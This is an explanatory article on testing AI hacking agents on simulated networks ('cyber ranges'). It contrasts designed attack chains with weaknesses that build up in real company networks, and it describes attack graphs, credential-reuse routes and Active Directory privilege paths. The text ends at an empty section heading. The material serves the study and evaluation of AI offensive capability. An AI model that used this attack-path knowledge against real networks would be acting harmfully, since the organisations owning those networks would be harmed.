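# Designed attack chains and naturally accumulated weaknesses in tests of AI hacking agents

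## Cyber ranges, attack chains and what a test score is taken to show

An AI hacking agent is a language model with software tools that let it attack computers without a person typing the commands. Its operator states a goal in ordinary words. The model proposes an action, such as listing the machines it can reach, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. This loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or exhausts its budget, which is the testers' limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls or time for one run.

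Government institutes and companies test AI hacking agents to learn what a criminal or a hostile state could do with them. They mostly use simulated networks, where an attack harms nobody. The builders of such a network plan how an attacker could get through it and place weaknesses along that route. In real networks, weaknesses accumulate unplanned, through hurried installations, forgotten accounts and missed updates. A high score on a simulated network therefore shows that an agent can get through by a planned route, but it is harder to say how well the agent would do on a network without one.

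### From puzzles to ranges

Intruders rarely get directly into the machine they want. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI attackers by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, lists the usual stages of an attack. The attacker gathers information about the target, takes control of a first machine or account (the foothold) and makes that access stable, collects passwords or other credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally reaches the objective. An attack chain is an ordered series of compromises in which each step makes the next one possible, as when a password on one machine opens a second.

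A model that can do each step of an attack may still fail at the whole chain. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, uses the term "atomic task" in *Introducing SOLVE+* for a single step, a focused problem in one area of security. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on such tasks but fail when they have to put several in order or recover from their own errors.

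Most early tests set atomic tasks in the form of capture-the-flag puzzles. The agent gets a connection to a vulnerable server that contains a hidden string of characters, the flag. It passes if it returns the string, so a program can grade it by comparing two pieces of text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, wanted a different kind of test. The typical puzzle runs on Linux and consists of a few small environments on a flat network, where each can see all the others and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Substantial red herrings are rare. Pass-or-fail grading also gives testers little information about how far a failed attempt got.

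The puzzles were also becoming too easy for the best models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A cyber range is an isolated simulated network where testers can safely run and measure attacks. Its machines sit in separate segments, and an agent may have to backtrack or use something it learned in one part of the network in another. Success can mean achieving a real effect, such as getting data out, whereas solving a puzzle only requires finding a string. Ghanem wanted ranges to be closer to an attack on a company, which he described as open-ended exploration through a series of vulnerabilities "that might not even lead you anywhere". The ranges that AISI went on to build are closer to that than any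 puzzle is, but, like puzzles, they are designed to have a solution. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines them as expert-built networks whose vulnerabilities are "arranged into sequential attack chains".

### A network of six machines

An invented example is used here to define the remaining terms. A small surveying firm has six machines, and the attacker's objective is to obtain its client records.

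| Machine | Ordinary use | What an intruder gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Reception PC | Bookings and e-mail | The foothold: one employee's account |
| File server | Shared documents | A script that contains the password of a maintenance account |
| Administrator's workstation | Looking after the other machines | A saved login for the database server |
| Database server | Client records | The objective |
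| Backup server | Nightly copies of the database | The same records, a day old |
| Print server | Printing | Nothing of use elsewhere |

Suppose this network is a range. Its designers want the agent to go from the reception PC to the file server, then to the administrator's workstation, and then to the database server. That three-step chain is the intended path. The password in the script and the saved login are planted weaknesses, flaws that the designers added so that an agent could find or exploit them.

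The print server runs old software, and an agent can take it over in minutes. But it stores no credentials and has no access to anything that matters, so it is a dead end, meaning a lead or partial compromise from which the agent cannot reach the objective.

Now suppose the range's builders made the reception PC and the backup server from one template, and forgot that both would keep the same administrator password. Anyone who controls the PC can then log in to the server and read yesterday's records. The shared password is a natural weakness, meaning one that arose from ordinary building, use or neglect with no tester in mind. It opens an unintended path, a working attack chain that the designers did not plan. Whether an agent that takes this path passes the test depends on how the designers worded the objective.

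An attack graph shows all of this in one diagram. Its points are states of access ("controls the file server"), and its arrows are the attack steps that lead from one state to another. The surveyors' graph has five arrows: three along the intended path, one from the reception PC to the backup server, and one from the reception PC to the print server, which leads no further. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses a similar diagram, the attack tree, to record what must be true before each step can work.

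The owners of a real system may know much less of its attack graph than the designers of a range, who know at least the part they designed. AISI has described a misconfiguration in a shared computing system that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data through five independent steps. A frontier model found the chain for under £150 in tokens. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

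Testers usually score an agent on a range by its end-to-end success, which is the share of runs in which it reaches the final objective, and by the average number of steps it completes. The two measures can give quite different impressions. If an agent always reaches the administrator's workstation, the second of three steps, and gets to the database in two runs out of ten, its end-to-end success is 20% but it completes an average of 2.2 steps out of 3.

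The difference grows as chains get longer. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, an agent would finish the surveyors' three-step path about 73% of the time and a 32-step path about 3% of the time.

### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network, has 32 steps and is probably the range whose results people cite most often. It has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network), and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI with its ranges, and AISI credits the firm's expertise in designing and building them in a statement on SpecterOps' page *Cyber Ranges for AI*. On the same page, the firm offers custom scenarios for testing "specific attack paths".

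The agent starts with access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its objective is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, which involves reconnaissance, stolen credentials, movement between machines and some reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The designers grouped the steps into nine milestones. In the original evaluation, the agent was a simple loop of reasoning and action with the standard attack tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. Runs could use up to 100 million tokens, and the earlier parts of long runs were condensed along the way so that the model could continue.

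In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since the three complete runs account for 96 steps, the seven incomplete ones must have averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus 4.6. The average of 22 therefore combines complete runs with runs that stopped around the middle.

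Results rose quickly after that. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that four publicly released models with closed weights (the developer keeps the model's parameters private) had solved the range by the summer, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

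Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 7% to 65%; with 6 in 10, it is about 26% to 88%. The general rise is clear enough from the step counts, but the difference between one model's 3 successes and another's 6 is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

The steps are also not equal units of work, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. Later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has not done half the work.

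Another problem with a sequential chain is that a step the agent cannot do hides its ability at every later step. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control equipment. The first Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure was little evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that even when a run stalls at a known step, the record of progress alone does not show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or could not keep a long plan going.

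### Reading the score as evidence about real networks

A model's score on The Last Ones matters mainly as evidence of whether it could break into the networks of real companies, hospitals and ministries, and readers make that inference quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, headlined its account of the April result "Anthropic's Claude Mythos can autonomously hack corporate networks". By contrast, in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, said existing tests are very far from measuring whether a model can "in a real environment, do something dangerous". He said this even though his own company's agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks.

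AISI's own reading falls between the two. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once it had access to the network. AISI added that its ranges are easier targets than real environments, because they lack active defenders and defensive software and do not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. It could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In May it again declined to say how the results would carry over to "defended, real-world systems".

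In the July assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI repeated those statements about defence. They also noted a difference unrelated to defence, which is that The Last Ones "contains an intentional attack path".

A designed attack chain may make the test easier than attacking a real firm, but it could also make it harder. In the surveyors' range, every run contains a route to the client records because the designers built one, and the password in the script helps the agent follow it. In a real firm with the same six machines, that password might have expired last year. Access to the file server would then not help even a very good agent reach the records, and the range score would be too high as a guide to that firm. Another firm might use one password on four machines and have left a departed administrator's account open. An agent that couldn't follow the designers' route might get in through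 one of those weaknesses, so the range score would be too low for that firm.

An agent's score on a cyber range can be well above or well below its success rate on real networks. In an invented example, an agent has a 30% chance of completing any given route that exists, so it scores 30% on a range with one route. If only 40% of real networks contain a route, and none contains more than one, it succeeds on 12% of them. If every real network contains three separate routes, it succeeds on about 66%, provided that its budget lets it try all three and that failing on one doesn't make it more likely to fail on the next. Which case is closer to reality depends on how many routes real networks contain and how agents search for them. A range score gives no information about the number of routes and little about how agents search.

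The absence of defenders is a separate issue from whether the attack route was planted. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant assessments will probably have to include people who can detect and counter an attack, which makes a test much more expensive and its result dependent on how good those people are. Their argument is strong, but it applies equally to networks with and without a planted route. Testers could add a vigilant security team to the surveyors' range and keep the intended path, or they could run an agent in an undefended copy of a real office where nobody planted anything. The agent's initial access is also a separate issue, as are the developers' safeguards against misuse, which UK AISI and CAISI had disabled on the American models.

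Testers have tended to change several of these things at once. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, differs from The Last Ones in having "stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise" (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Comparing scores on the two ranges therefore cannot isolate the effect of the planted route.

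## How a test network is built backward from one attack path

The designers of a cyber range usually start by choosing the attack's objective. They then work out a series of compromises that would lead to it and build a network in which that series works.

### From the objective to a frozen network

To build the surveying firm's test network, the designers start with the objective, the client records on the database server, because a grading program needs a defined objective to check for success or failure. They then work backward along the intended path to the reception PC, working out what the attacker must already have to enter each machine. This gives them an ordered list of steps, and testers can record progress at each one.

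*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate break-ins, calls such a plan the blueprint. The blueprint sets out the attack chain and the abilities the scenario should test. The builders then carry out the planned attack on a real machine and turn the traces it leaves into a scoring checklist, so the scoring is based on the same chain as the network. Each item on the checklist has a pass-or-fail criterion and a source of evidence.

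Every step then needs a weakness, since a step without one would stop all agents at the same place, whatever their skill. Adding these weaknesses can be automated, as in MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks that Singer, Lucas and colleagues built in *Incalmo* (2025) to test attack agents. For 30 of the networks, a program creates two to four subnets with 7 to 15 machines each and makes 30% of the machines outside the internet-facing subnet into goals. It then generates a route from the attacker's machine to each goal. Wherever a route crosses from one machine to another, the program randomly picks a software flaw or a misconfiguration that allows the crossing.

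Control of one machine is often not enough to enter the next, so designers also place credentials or documents that connect the steps. Skandylas and Asplund (2026), in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, treat this as a problem of locks and keys, an idea they take from video game quest design. Their program first generates the network, then locks some of its connections to divide it into areas, and picks one area as the attacker's starting point. Next, it chooses a lock on the edge of the areas the attacker can already reach, hides the key (such as a password) somewhere in those areas, and counts whatever lies behind the lock as reachable too. It repeats this for each lock and places the objectives last, preferably away from the keys and the starting point.

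This procedure guarantees that the attacker can reach every key before needing it. In the surveyors' network, it would rule out storing the maintenance password only on the administrator's workstation, as a real firm could, because the attacker cannot enter that workstation without the password.

The designers can now add background machines, such as the print server and a few more office PCs. The chain doesn't need them, but without them the agent would have nothing to search through. The designers have to limit how many they add, because each extra machine can use up some of the agent's budget.

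Someone must then check that the chain works. A mistyped password would give every agent a score of zero, and the testers might blame the agents. The AI Security Institute lists "verifying solvability" among the good practices that Inspect Cyber, its software for building such tests, is meant to encourage. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) describes a generator that rejects any scenario in which a step needs something that no earlier step supplies. After deployment, a script goes through the steps in order, solving some automatically but leaving a participant or a separate attack program to exploit the vulnerable machines. All 226 of the paper's scenarios passed the checks, which cover 867 steps, 457 of them based on vulnerable software. Because the script does not carry out the exploits itself, this is good evidence that the pieces were in place but weaker evidence that an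 attacker could complete the whole chain.

Finally, the designers save the network's software versions, passwords and addresses so that every run starts from the same state. Otherwise, a second agent might do worse only because the first one had changed a password.

### RangeFactory

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated most of this procedure in *RangeFactory*. They started from 257 test environments, each with one publicly known software flaw, and turned 239 of them into reusable records. The flaws affect 122 products and became public between 2010 and 2026. The other 18 environments lacked files or didn't reproduce their flaw reliably.

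To make a record, an AI agent attacks the vulnerable software in isolation, using public material about the flaw. A separate program checks the result against an objective hidden from the agent. The record contains a copy of the vulnerable environment, the access an attacker needs beforehand, the access the attack provides, the procedure that worked, and any files it uses.

A second agent tests what access the attack provides by trying actions from the compromised machine. The six possible capabilities are running commands, reading files, writing files, contacting other machines from that position in the network, obtaining a credential, and logging in with one. RangeFactory counts a capability only if a trial has confirmed it. It keeps claims from documentation and the agent's own inferences as notes that cannot support a chain.

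The chain's shape comes from one of five templates, each describing a company-style network with three tiers, such as an internet-facing zone, a zone for internal applications and a zone for data. Each tier has one slot for a vulnerable machine, and the attacker must pass through the slots in order. Each template can be combined with four different amounts of background machinery, which gives 20 configurations.

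A program fills the slots from the outside in, keeping a list of the machines, capabilities and credentials the attacker would hold at each step, and of the services within reach. A record fits the next slot only if this list covers everything its attack requires. Suppose the flaw in the outer tier lets an attacker read files but not run commands. An attack on the middle tier that has to start from a command on the outer machine doesn't fit, so the program tries another record. If the outer flaw does let the attacker run commands, the program also assumes the attacker can read the files open to the user account running them and contact the neighbouring network. It doesn't assume the attacker has any passwords, which have to come from a specific source.

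The program also checks practical conditions noted in the recorded procedures. For instance, an attack may require the victim's machine to open a connection back to the attacker, which the template's firewall rules may forbid. Jiang and colleagues' program examined 23,789 proposed combinations and rejected 21,949 on such grounds. The remaining 1,840 consisted of 460 chains, each at four network sizes.

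Some conflicts appear only when the machines run together, such as when a compromised machine lacks a tool that the next attack needs. RangeFactory therefore deploys every candidate and has an agent carry out the whole attack, guided by the recorded procedures and limited to 300 turns and one hour. The agent, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, must meet a hidden objective in each tier, in order. If it fails, another agent diagnoses the failure. RangeFactory allows a guided retry if the attack was poorly executed, but if two flaws conflict, it rejects the candidate and records the conflict for later combinations.

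The whole attack succeeded on 1,148 candidates, or 62.4%, and these became the accepted ranges. They contain 287 distinct chains at four sizes each, so 287 is the better measure of their variety. The totals imply that each chain either worked at all four sizes or failed at all four, so background machines apparently did not affect whether an agent with instructions could finish.

### Random combinations of weaknesses

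Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the matching contributes. They took 200 proposals from each of four methods of combining flaws and gave each method the same validation budget.

| Method | What the program considers before deployment | Network passed its technical checks | Whole attack demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | Nothing about the flaws | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Metadata matching | Published descriptions of the flaws and services | 91.0% | 13.5% |
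| Capability matching | Whether each attack provides the access that the next one needs | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| Full orchestration | Capabilities and the recorded practical conditions | 95.0% | 60.0% |

A complete attack was demonstrated in only 8 of the 200 random networks, although most passed their technical checks and an agent had already exploited each of their flaws in isolation. With full orchestration, the number was 120. Another 70 of the fully orchestrated networks passed the technical checks without yielding a complete attack, which is a good argument for running the attack before accepting a network.

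The result suggests that a network can have an exploitable weakness in every section and still have no complete attack path. If natural weaknesses resembled random combinations, attackers on real networks would often take over a machine or two and get no further, and range scores would overstate how well agents would do on real networks.

But the 4.0% is weak evidence about how often real networks contain a route. Each random network had one vulnerable machine per tier, so a single mismatch ended the attack. Real networks can have many weaknesses in each section, and only one combination has to work. In an invented example with three tiers, each of the two links between them works one time in five, which gives the same 4%. If every tier has three weaknesses instead of one, and all the links are independent, the chance of at least one complete route rises to about 56%.

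Real weaknesses also aren't independent of one another, and they aren't all software flaws. A reused password, like the one behind the surveyors' unintended path, can connect parts of a network that share no software flaw. Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to three-step, unbranched chains in networks of Linux containers (lightweight isolated environments). They do not claim to cover Windows domains, which many companies use to manage accounts centrally, or cloud permission systems.

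A failed validation doesn't prove that no route exists, either. Kimi K3, given the same instructions and budget, completed 12 of 150 candidates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed to complete. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't label rejected candidates invalid, but they still leave them out of the benchmark. As a result, agents are tested only on networks in which another agent has already completed an attack. The selection probably also favours chains that are easier to carry out.

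### Expert designers

Experts can design networks that a generator would struggle to produce, but the work is slow. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that specialists spent up to 30 person-months on two attack paths for a three-day defence exercise in Singapore. They had to find attacks that worked, set up the software for controlling compromised machines, and link everything into a coherent story.

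Ghanem thinks such a story is hard to generate automatically. A typical generator combines a stock of attack methods in different ways. He says this misses details such as a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of a network that leaks information about the design of another part. Writing that PDF requires keeping the whole network in mind. A program like RangeFactory's can check that one machine gives access to the next, but would have more trouble checking that a document makes sense in context. The story also helps the agent, since an intruder may learn where to go next from a document that makes the network coherent.

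A range designed by experts can still be unrealistic. Many ranges were built to train people, and Ghanem said these often have "artificially narrow action spaces", demonstrating a particular vulnerability and giving the player few other options that seem worth trying. Other ranges suited the simpler learning systems of the early 2020s. He suspected that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. AISI built its own, using virtual machines on dedicated servers so that it could include Windows, firewalls and monitoring. A range built this way can allow wider exploration and contain more false leads, but it still has a planned attack chain.

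SpecterOps presents that chain as an advantage. It sells ranges with "known completion paths" and defined boundaries, based on attacks its staff have carried out in clients' networks. It calls these attacks its "greatest hits". That marketing phrase fairly describes how the firm selects its material, because routes that failed would not be on the list. Customers can test an agent on one obstacle or a whole scenario. The firm guarantees that a route exists but doesn't require the agent to follow it.

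AEGIS, the system that Tung and colleagues built, works in the opposite direction, starting with a finished exercise network (46 machines in their trial) and looking for a path through it. With full access to every machine, it lists the installed software, searches for known flaws and tries each attack separately from a nearby machine. It also proposes misconfigurations and tricks to play on users. Then it searches for a sequence that reaches a goal chosen by the operators, running the attacks as it goes. AEGIS reduced the work from months to days. The builders didn't have to arrange the network around this path, so the method is closer to how an intruder finds a route in a real company. But once the organisers adopt the path for an exercise, it is a known path like any other.

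### Networks rebuilt from a breach

Designers can also copy an attack chain from a real breach. MHBench includes a replica of the network that attackers entered at the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, and another network inspired by the 2021 attack on the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. There are strong grounds for calling such networks realistic, because the route worked in a real attack, but they tend to leave out most of what the attackers tried along the way.

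*Data Protection*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the Equifax attack based on the company's account. The attackers entered through a known flaw in a website where customers disputed errors in their credit reports. They searched the connected databases and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which extended their access from the site's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries, only some of which returned personal data, and stayed for about 76 days before Equifax noticed. SecurityWeek, covering a congressional investigation, reports that they found unencrypted personal data 265 times. If each find came from one query, about 97% of the queries found none.

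The replica has 50 machines. Two are web servers with the original flaw, and 48 are database servers with invented consumer records. One of the web servers, chosen at random, holds a file with logins for all 48 databases. The other is a dead end. Singer and colleagues say that public information doesn't show how many other credentials the real file held, and they assumed there were no others. Every login in the replica's file therefore opens a database that holds the target data. An agent that finds the file has little left to search for, whereas the real attackers went on to run thousands of unproductive queries.

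This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the record, and it would be hard to do better. Investigators have good reason to concentrate on how the attackers got in and what they took. But even careful rebuilding can't correct for a selection effect. Breach reports cover only networks that were breached, so replicas aren't based on companies whose scattered weaknesses never added up to an attack path.

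### The case for a known path

When an agent fails on a range whose attack chain somebody has already completed, testers know that it missed something it could have found. Failure on a real company's network is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find. This gives testers good reason to prefer a range when they want to know whether an agent can carry out a long attack at all.

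Designing the path in advance also lets testers give partial credit. Ghanem described breaking a task into predetermined checkpoints, which testers can do only if they know roughly what order the attack will take. They can instead have another program review an agent's logs and summarise where it got stuck, but the result is a judgement rather than a count of checkpoints reached. RangeFactory's hidden objectives serve as checkpoints when Jiang and colleagues test other agents on its ranges. From these they could tell, for example, that between a quarter and a half of the runs that took over the outer machine failed later in the chain.

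Anthropic used the stages of the Equifax replica to compare two of its models. With only a command line and standard attack tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for files, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without finding the target network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every stage, from discovering the servers to removing data, in 2 of 5 trials. The success rates of zero and 40% show which model was better, and the stages also show that the older model stopped before attempting the break-in.

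Fixed networks make such comparisons fairer. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems with the same prompts and budgets and verified the results automatically. Its benchmark includes eight company-like ranges with 156 internal machines. Testers can also have people attack the same network. SpecterOps offers comparisons with human completion rates, and Ghanem said that AISI was paying more attention to human baselines for its custom puzzles. Puzzles from public competitions had come with baselines, because hundreds of people had already tried them.

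These are good reasons to compare agents on a known path, but they don't show that the score predicts performance on real networks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), reaches a similar conclusion about benchmarks with many connected machines. According to the survey, these benchmarks are useful for measuring whether an agent can move between machines and coordinate a long attack, but they don't yet support direct conclusions about large companies because their networks are small, simple and unchanging compared with real ones.

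## How weaknesses accumulate in real networks and what paths they form

Attack paths in a company's network form without anyone planning them, from permissions, logins and shortcuts that each made sense to somebody at the time. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) attributes these paths to the combined effect of "locally reasonable decisions" to grant extra privileges, an effect that large organisations had no tools to see.

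### From routine administration to an attack path

Most research on this subject concerns Active Directory, Microsoft's service for managing the users, computers and permissions of a Windows network. Dunagan and colleagues built their attack graphs from data on who has administrator rights on each machine in such a network, directly or through a group, and who has logged in to it. An intruder who controls a machine can act as anyone logged in to it and take over every machine on which that person has administrator rights. Other people are logged in to those machines, so the process repeats. Dunagan and colleagues call this an identity snowball attack, and it needs no software flaw.

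*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes the design that Microsoft recommends against such attacks. Administrators sort accounts and machines into tiers by how much power they have. A higher tier may control a lower one but never the reverse, and nobody uses a higher-tier account to log in to a lower-tier machine. A network that keeps both rules has no route from a lower tier to a higher one. According to Ngo, real networks drift from this design because administrators work under pressure, old systems and permissions go unnoticed, and some people's jobs span two tiers. Each violation can add an arrow to the attack graph from a lower tier to a higher one.

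Permissions often outlast the reason for them. Dunagan and colleagues identified typical cases with one organisation's administrators. In one, people change roles and keep their rights over servers they no longer run. In another, an administrator opens a demonstration machine to a large existing group because nobody has decided who will present, and forgets to remove the access afterwards.

Powerful accounts cause a different problem. When an administrator with rights over hundreds of machines logs in to an ordinary one for a small job, whoever controls that machine can then use the administrator's account. Scripts create the same risk on a larger scale. The easiest way to update software everywhere is to have a script log in to every machine with one account that administers them all, but then an intruder on any machine can take over the rest.

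A merger adds a whole second network at once. SpecterOps (2025), in a datasheet for its attack-path software, lists mergers and successive generations of administrators among the sources of the problems the software is sold to fix. The datasheet is marketing, but the claim about mergers is plausible, because staff of the two firms need each other's files quickly and administrators may connect the networks before anyone has reviewed the permissions in either.

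An unused permission causes no trouble, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes networks where all ordinary users were administrators of every workstation, sometimes for years, without anyone knowing. The report argues that access reviews miss such dangers because they check permissions one at a time, while an attacker combines them. Sometimes a product is part of the cause. VMware's ESXi, which runs virtual machines, used to give full control to any directory group with a particular name, whoever had created it. In several networks, SpecterOps found routes to that group from groups as broad as all logged-in users.

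Repairs are slow and often incomplete. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on Verizon's yearly breach report, reports that half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions at suppliers and other outside firms took close to eight months to fix. Only 23% of these firms completely closed their gaps in multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). In the meantime, a firm may have closed one attack route and left another open.

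### Measuring the shape of the paths

Suppose the surveying firm is now a real company with ten years of history. It has the same six machines as the range, but different weaknesses.

| An intruder on this machine | can enter this one | because |
|---|---|---|
| Reception PC | Backup server | Both came from one template and share an administrator password |
| Reception PC | File server | All staff got administrator rights during an office move and kept them |
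| File server | Database server | An administrator saved a login there during a repair |
| Reception PC | Print server | It runs old software |
| File server | Print server | A shared folder holds a printing password from a firm that the surveyors took over |
| Backup server | Print server | An old backup job uses the same printing password |
| Administrator's workstation | Database server | The workstation still has its saved login |

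The login saved on the administrator's workstation is still a weakness, but an intruder who starts at the reception PC can no longer reach that workstation because the maintenance password in the script has expired.

This network can be compared with the range on four measures. The first is the share of weaknesses that lie on at least one route from the foothold to the objective. The second is the number of separate paths, which is the largest number of routes that can be chosen so that no two share a weakness. It equals the smallest number of repairs that would cut the attacker off. The third is path length, the number of steps on the shortest route. The fourth is the importance of each choke point, a machine or account that many routes pass through, measured as the share of routes that use it.

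The designed version in the next table is the range as its designers planned it, without the shared password they overlooked. It has four weaknesses, three on the intended path and one on the print server.

| Measure | Designed | Accumulated | Accumulated, after two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Share on a route to the client records | 75% | 43% | 0% |
| Separate paths | 1 | 2 | 0 |
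| Shortest path | 3 steps | 1 step | No path |
| Routes through the busiest intermediate machine | 100% | 50% | No routes |

A smaller share of the weaknesses in the accumulated network is useful to an attacker than in the designed network, but its records are easier to steal. It has a second path, and its shortest path reaches yesterday's copy of the records in one step.

The two repairs are setting a new password on the backup server and removing the saved login from the file server. Together they block every path to the records, although the network still has more weaknesses than the range. If the firm makes only the first repair, an agent can still reach the records in two steps through the file server.

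### Attack graphs of real organisations

An attack graph shows how to break into an organisation's network, so few organisations let anyone publish theirs. Dunagan and colleagues obtained data covering eight and a half days in March 2007 from one large, unnamed organisation. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, with about 4.5 million arrows between them. The team picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to and counted how many others an intruder could take over from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could take over more than 1,000 machines.

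That count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder can wait for them. Dunagan and colleagues also tried the opposite assumption, that no login recurs and each is useful only at the moment it happens. An intruder starting from the median machine in a sample of 100 starting machines could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

In the model, a small number of changes removed most of the dangerous starting points. Removing administrator rights from nine large groups and securing 69 scripts reduced them from 981 to 453, and ten rounds of carefully chosen changes reduced them to 41. Simpler clean-ups left far more than 41. Withdrawing the rights of 167 large groups left over 500, because routes through powerful accounts' logins survived. Limiting the most exposed accounts to one machine each left over 770, and doing both left over 240.

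These results are strong evidence that an intruder could spread widely through one organisation's network. However, they are nearly twenty years old and do not show whether the intruder could reach a particular objective.

*ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) compared a university's Active Directory graph, which has about 100,000 points and 1.2 million arrows, with synthetic graphs of similar size. Only about 0.02% of the university's regular users, or about six of roughly 30,000, had a route to the Domain Admins group, whose members control the whole directory. Some choke points each carried more than 80% of the shortest routes.

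Two older generators, DBCreator and ADSimulator, assign permissions at random, and the busiest choke points in their graphs carried only 20–40% of the shortest routes. Nguyen and colleagues then used GoodHound, a tool that picks out the links most worth removing. To eliminate the shortest attack paths, it had to remove about 600 links from an ADSimulator graph but only 29 from a graph made with ADSynth's secure setting, in line with the result for the university. ADSynth's misconfiguration rates are adjustable, so some of its resemblance to the university comes from choosing the right setting, but the contrast with random permissions is still informative.

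Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) offer a likely explanation for the concentration in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*. They describe a real directory as a tree that follows the organisation chart, plus extra links for exceptions, such as a human-resources account that needs data on a marketing computer. If only a few of these links cross between branches, many routes must share them. Permissions assigned at random don't follow the chart, so the routes spread out. A range builder who places weaknesses at random would therefore not reproduce what accumulates in an organisation like this university.

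SpecterOps reports in its datasheet that, on average, over 70% of users have a path to the most powerful accounts and systems, a share thousands of times higher than the university's. The figure comes from a vendor, and organisations that seek out its product may have worse networks than most. The target is also broader than the Domain Admins group. But a single mistake can create a gap this large. If a group containing every employee gets administrator rights on one machine where a domain administrator is logged in, the share of users with a path goes from almost nothing to 100%.

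The largest counts of weaknesses that lead nowhere also come from a vendor. XM Cyber's *The State of Exposure Management in 2024* (2024) covers more than 40 million exposures that the company's software found during 2023, with analysis by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. An exposure is a pairing of an item, such as a machine or account, with an attack technique that works on it. Of these exposures, 74% were dead ends, and about 2% affected critical assets or lay on choke points leading to them. The Cyentia Institute's summary of *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) reports almost identical figures for the year before, 75% and 2% of more than 60 million exposures.

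The 2024 report is unclear about the remaining 24%, since one of its diagrams describes everything outside the 2% as not leading to critical assets. The useful share is between 2% and 26%, depending on the reading. Both figures are far below the 75% in the surveyors' range, or the 100% in RangeFactory's networks, where every vulnerable machine is a link in the chain. But even 2% is about 300 exposures at the median organisation, which had about 15,000 in a month.

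Where routes exist, they seem to be short. XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) reported that attackers could reach 70% of critical assets in companies' own networks within three steps. Guo and colleagues also expect attackers' paths to be short, but call this an unproven observation. These lengths are not comparable with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, because one arrow in an attack graph can represent work that a range may score as several steps, including finding the next machine and getting a technique to work on it.

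Vendors' counts of attack paths are less useful than they look because many paths can share a single step. According to SpecterOps' *See Your Enterprise Like an Attacker*, removing one choke point cuts more than 17,000 attack paths on average. Suppose 170 employees can each take over any of 100 workstations, and the same administrator is logged in to all 100 workstations. That makes 17,000 paths, but they all run through the administrator's account. Securing that account closes every path, and an agent that can't take it over can't complete any of them.

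### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

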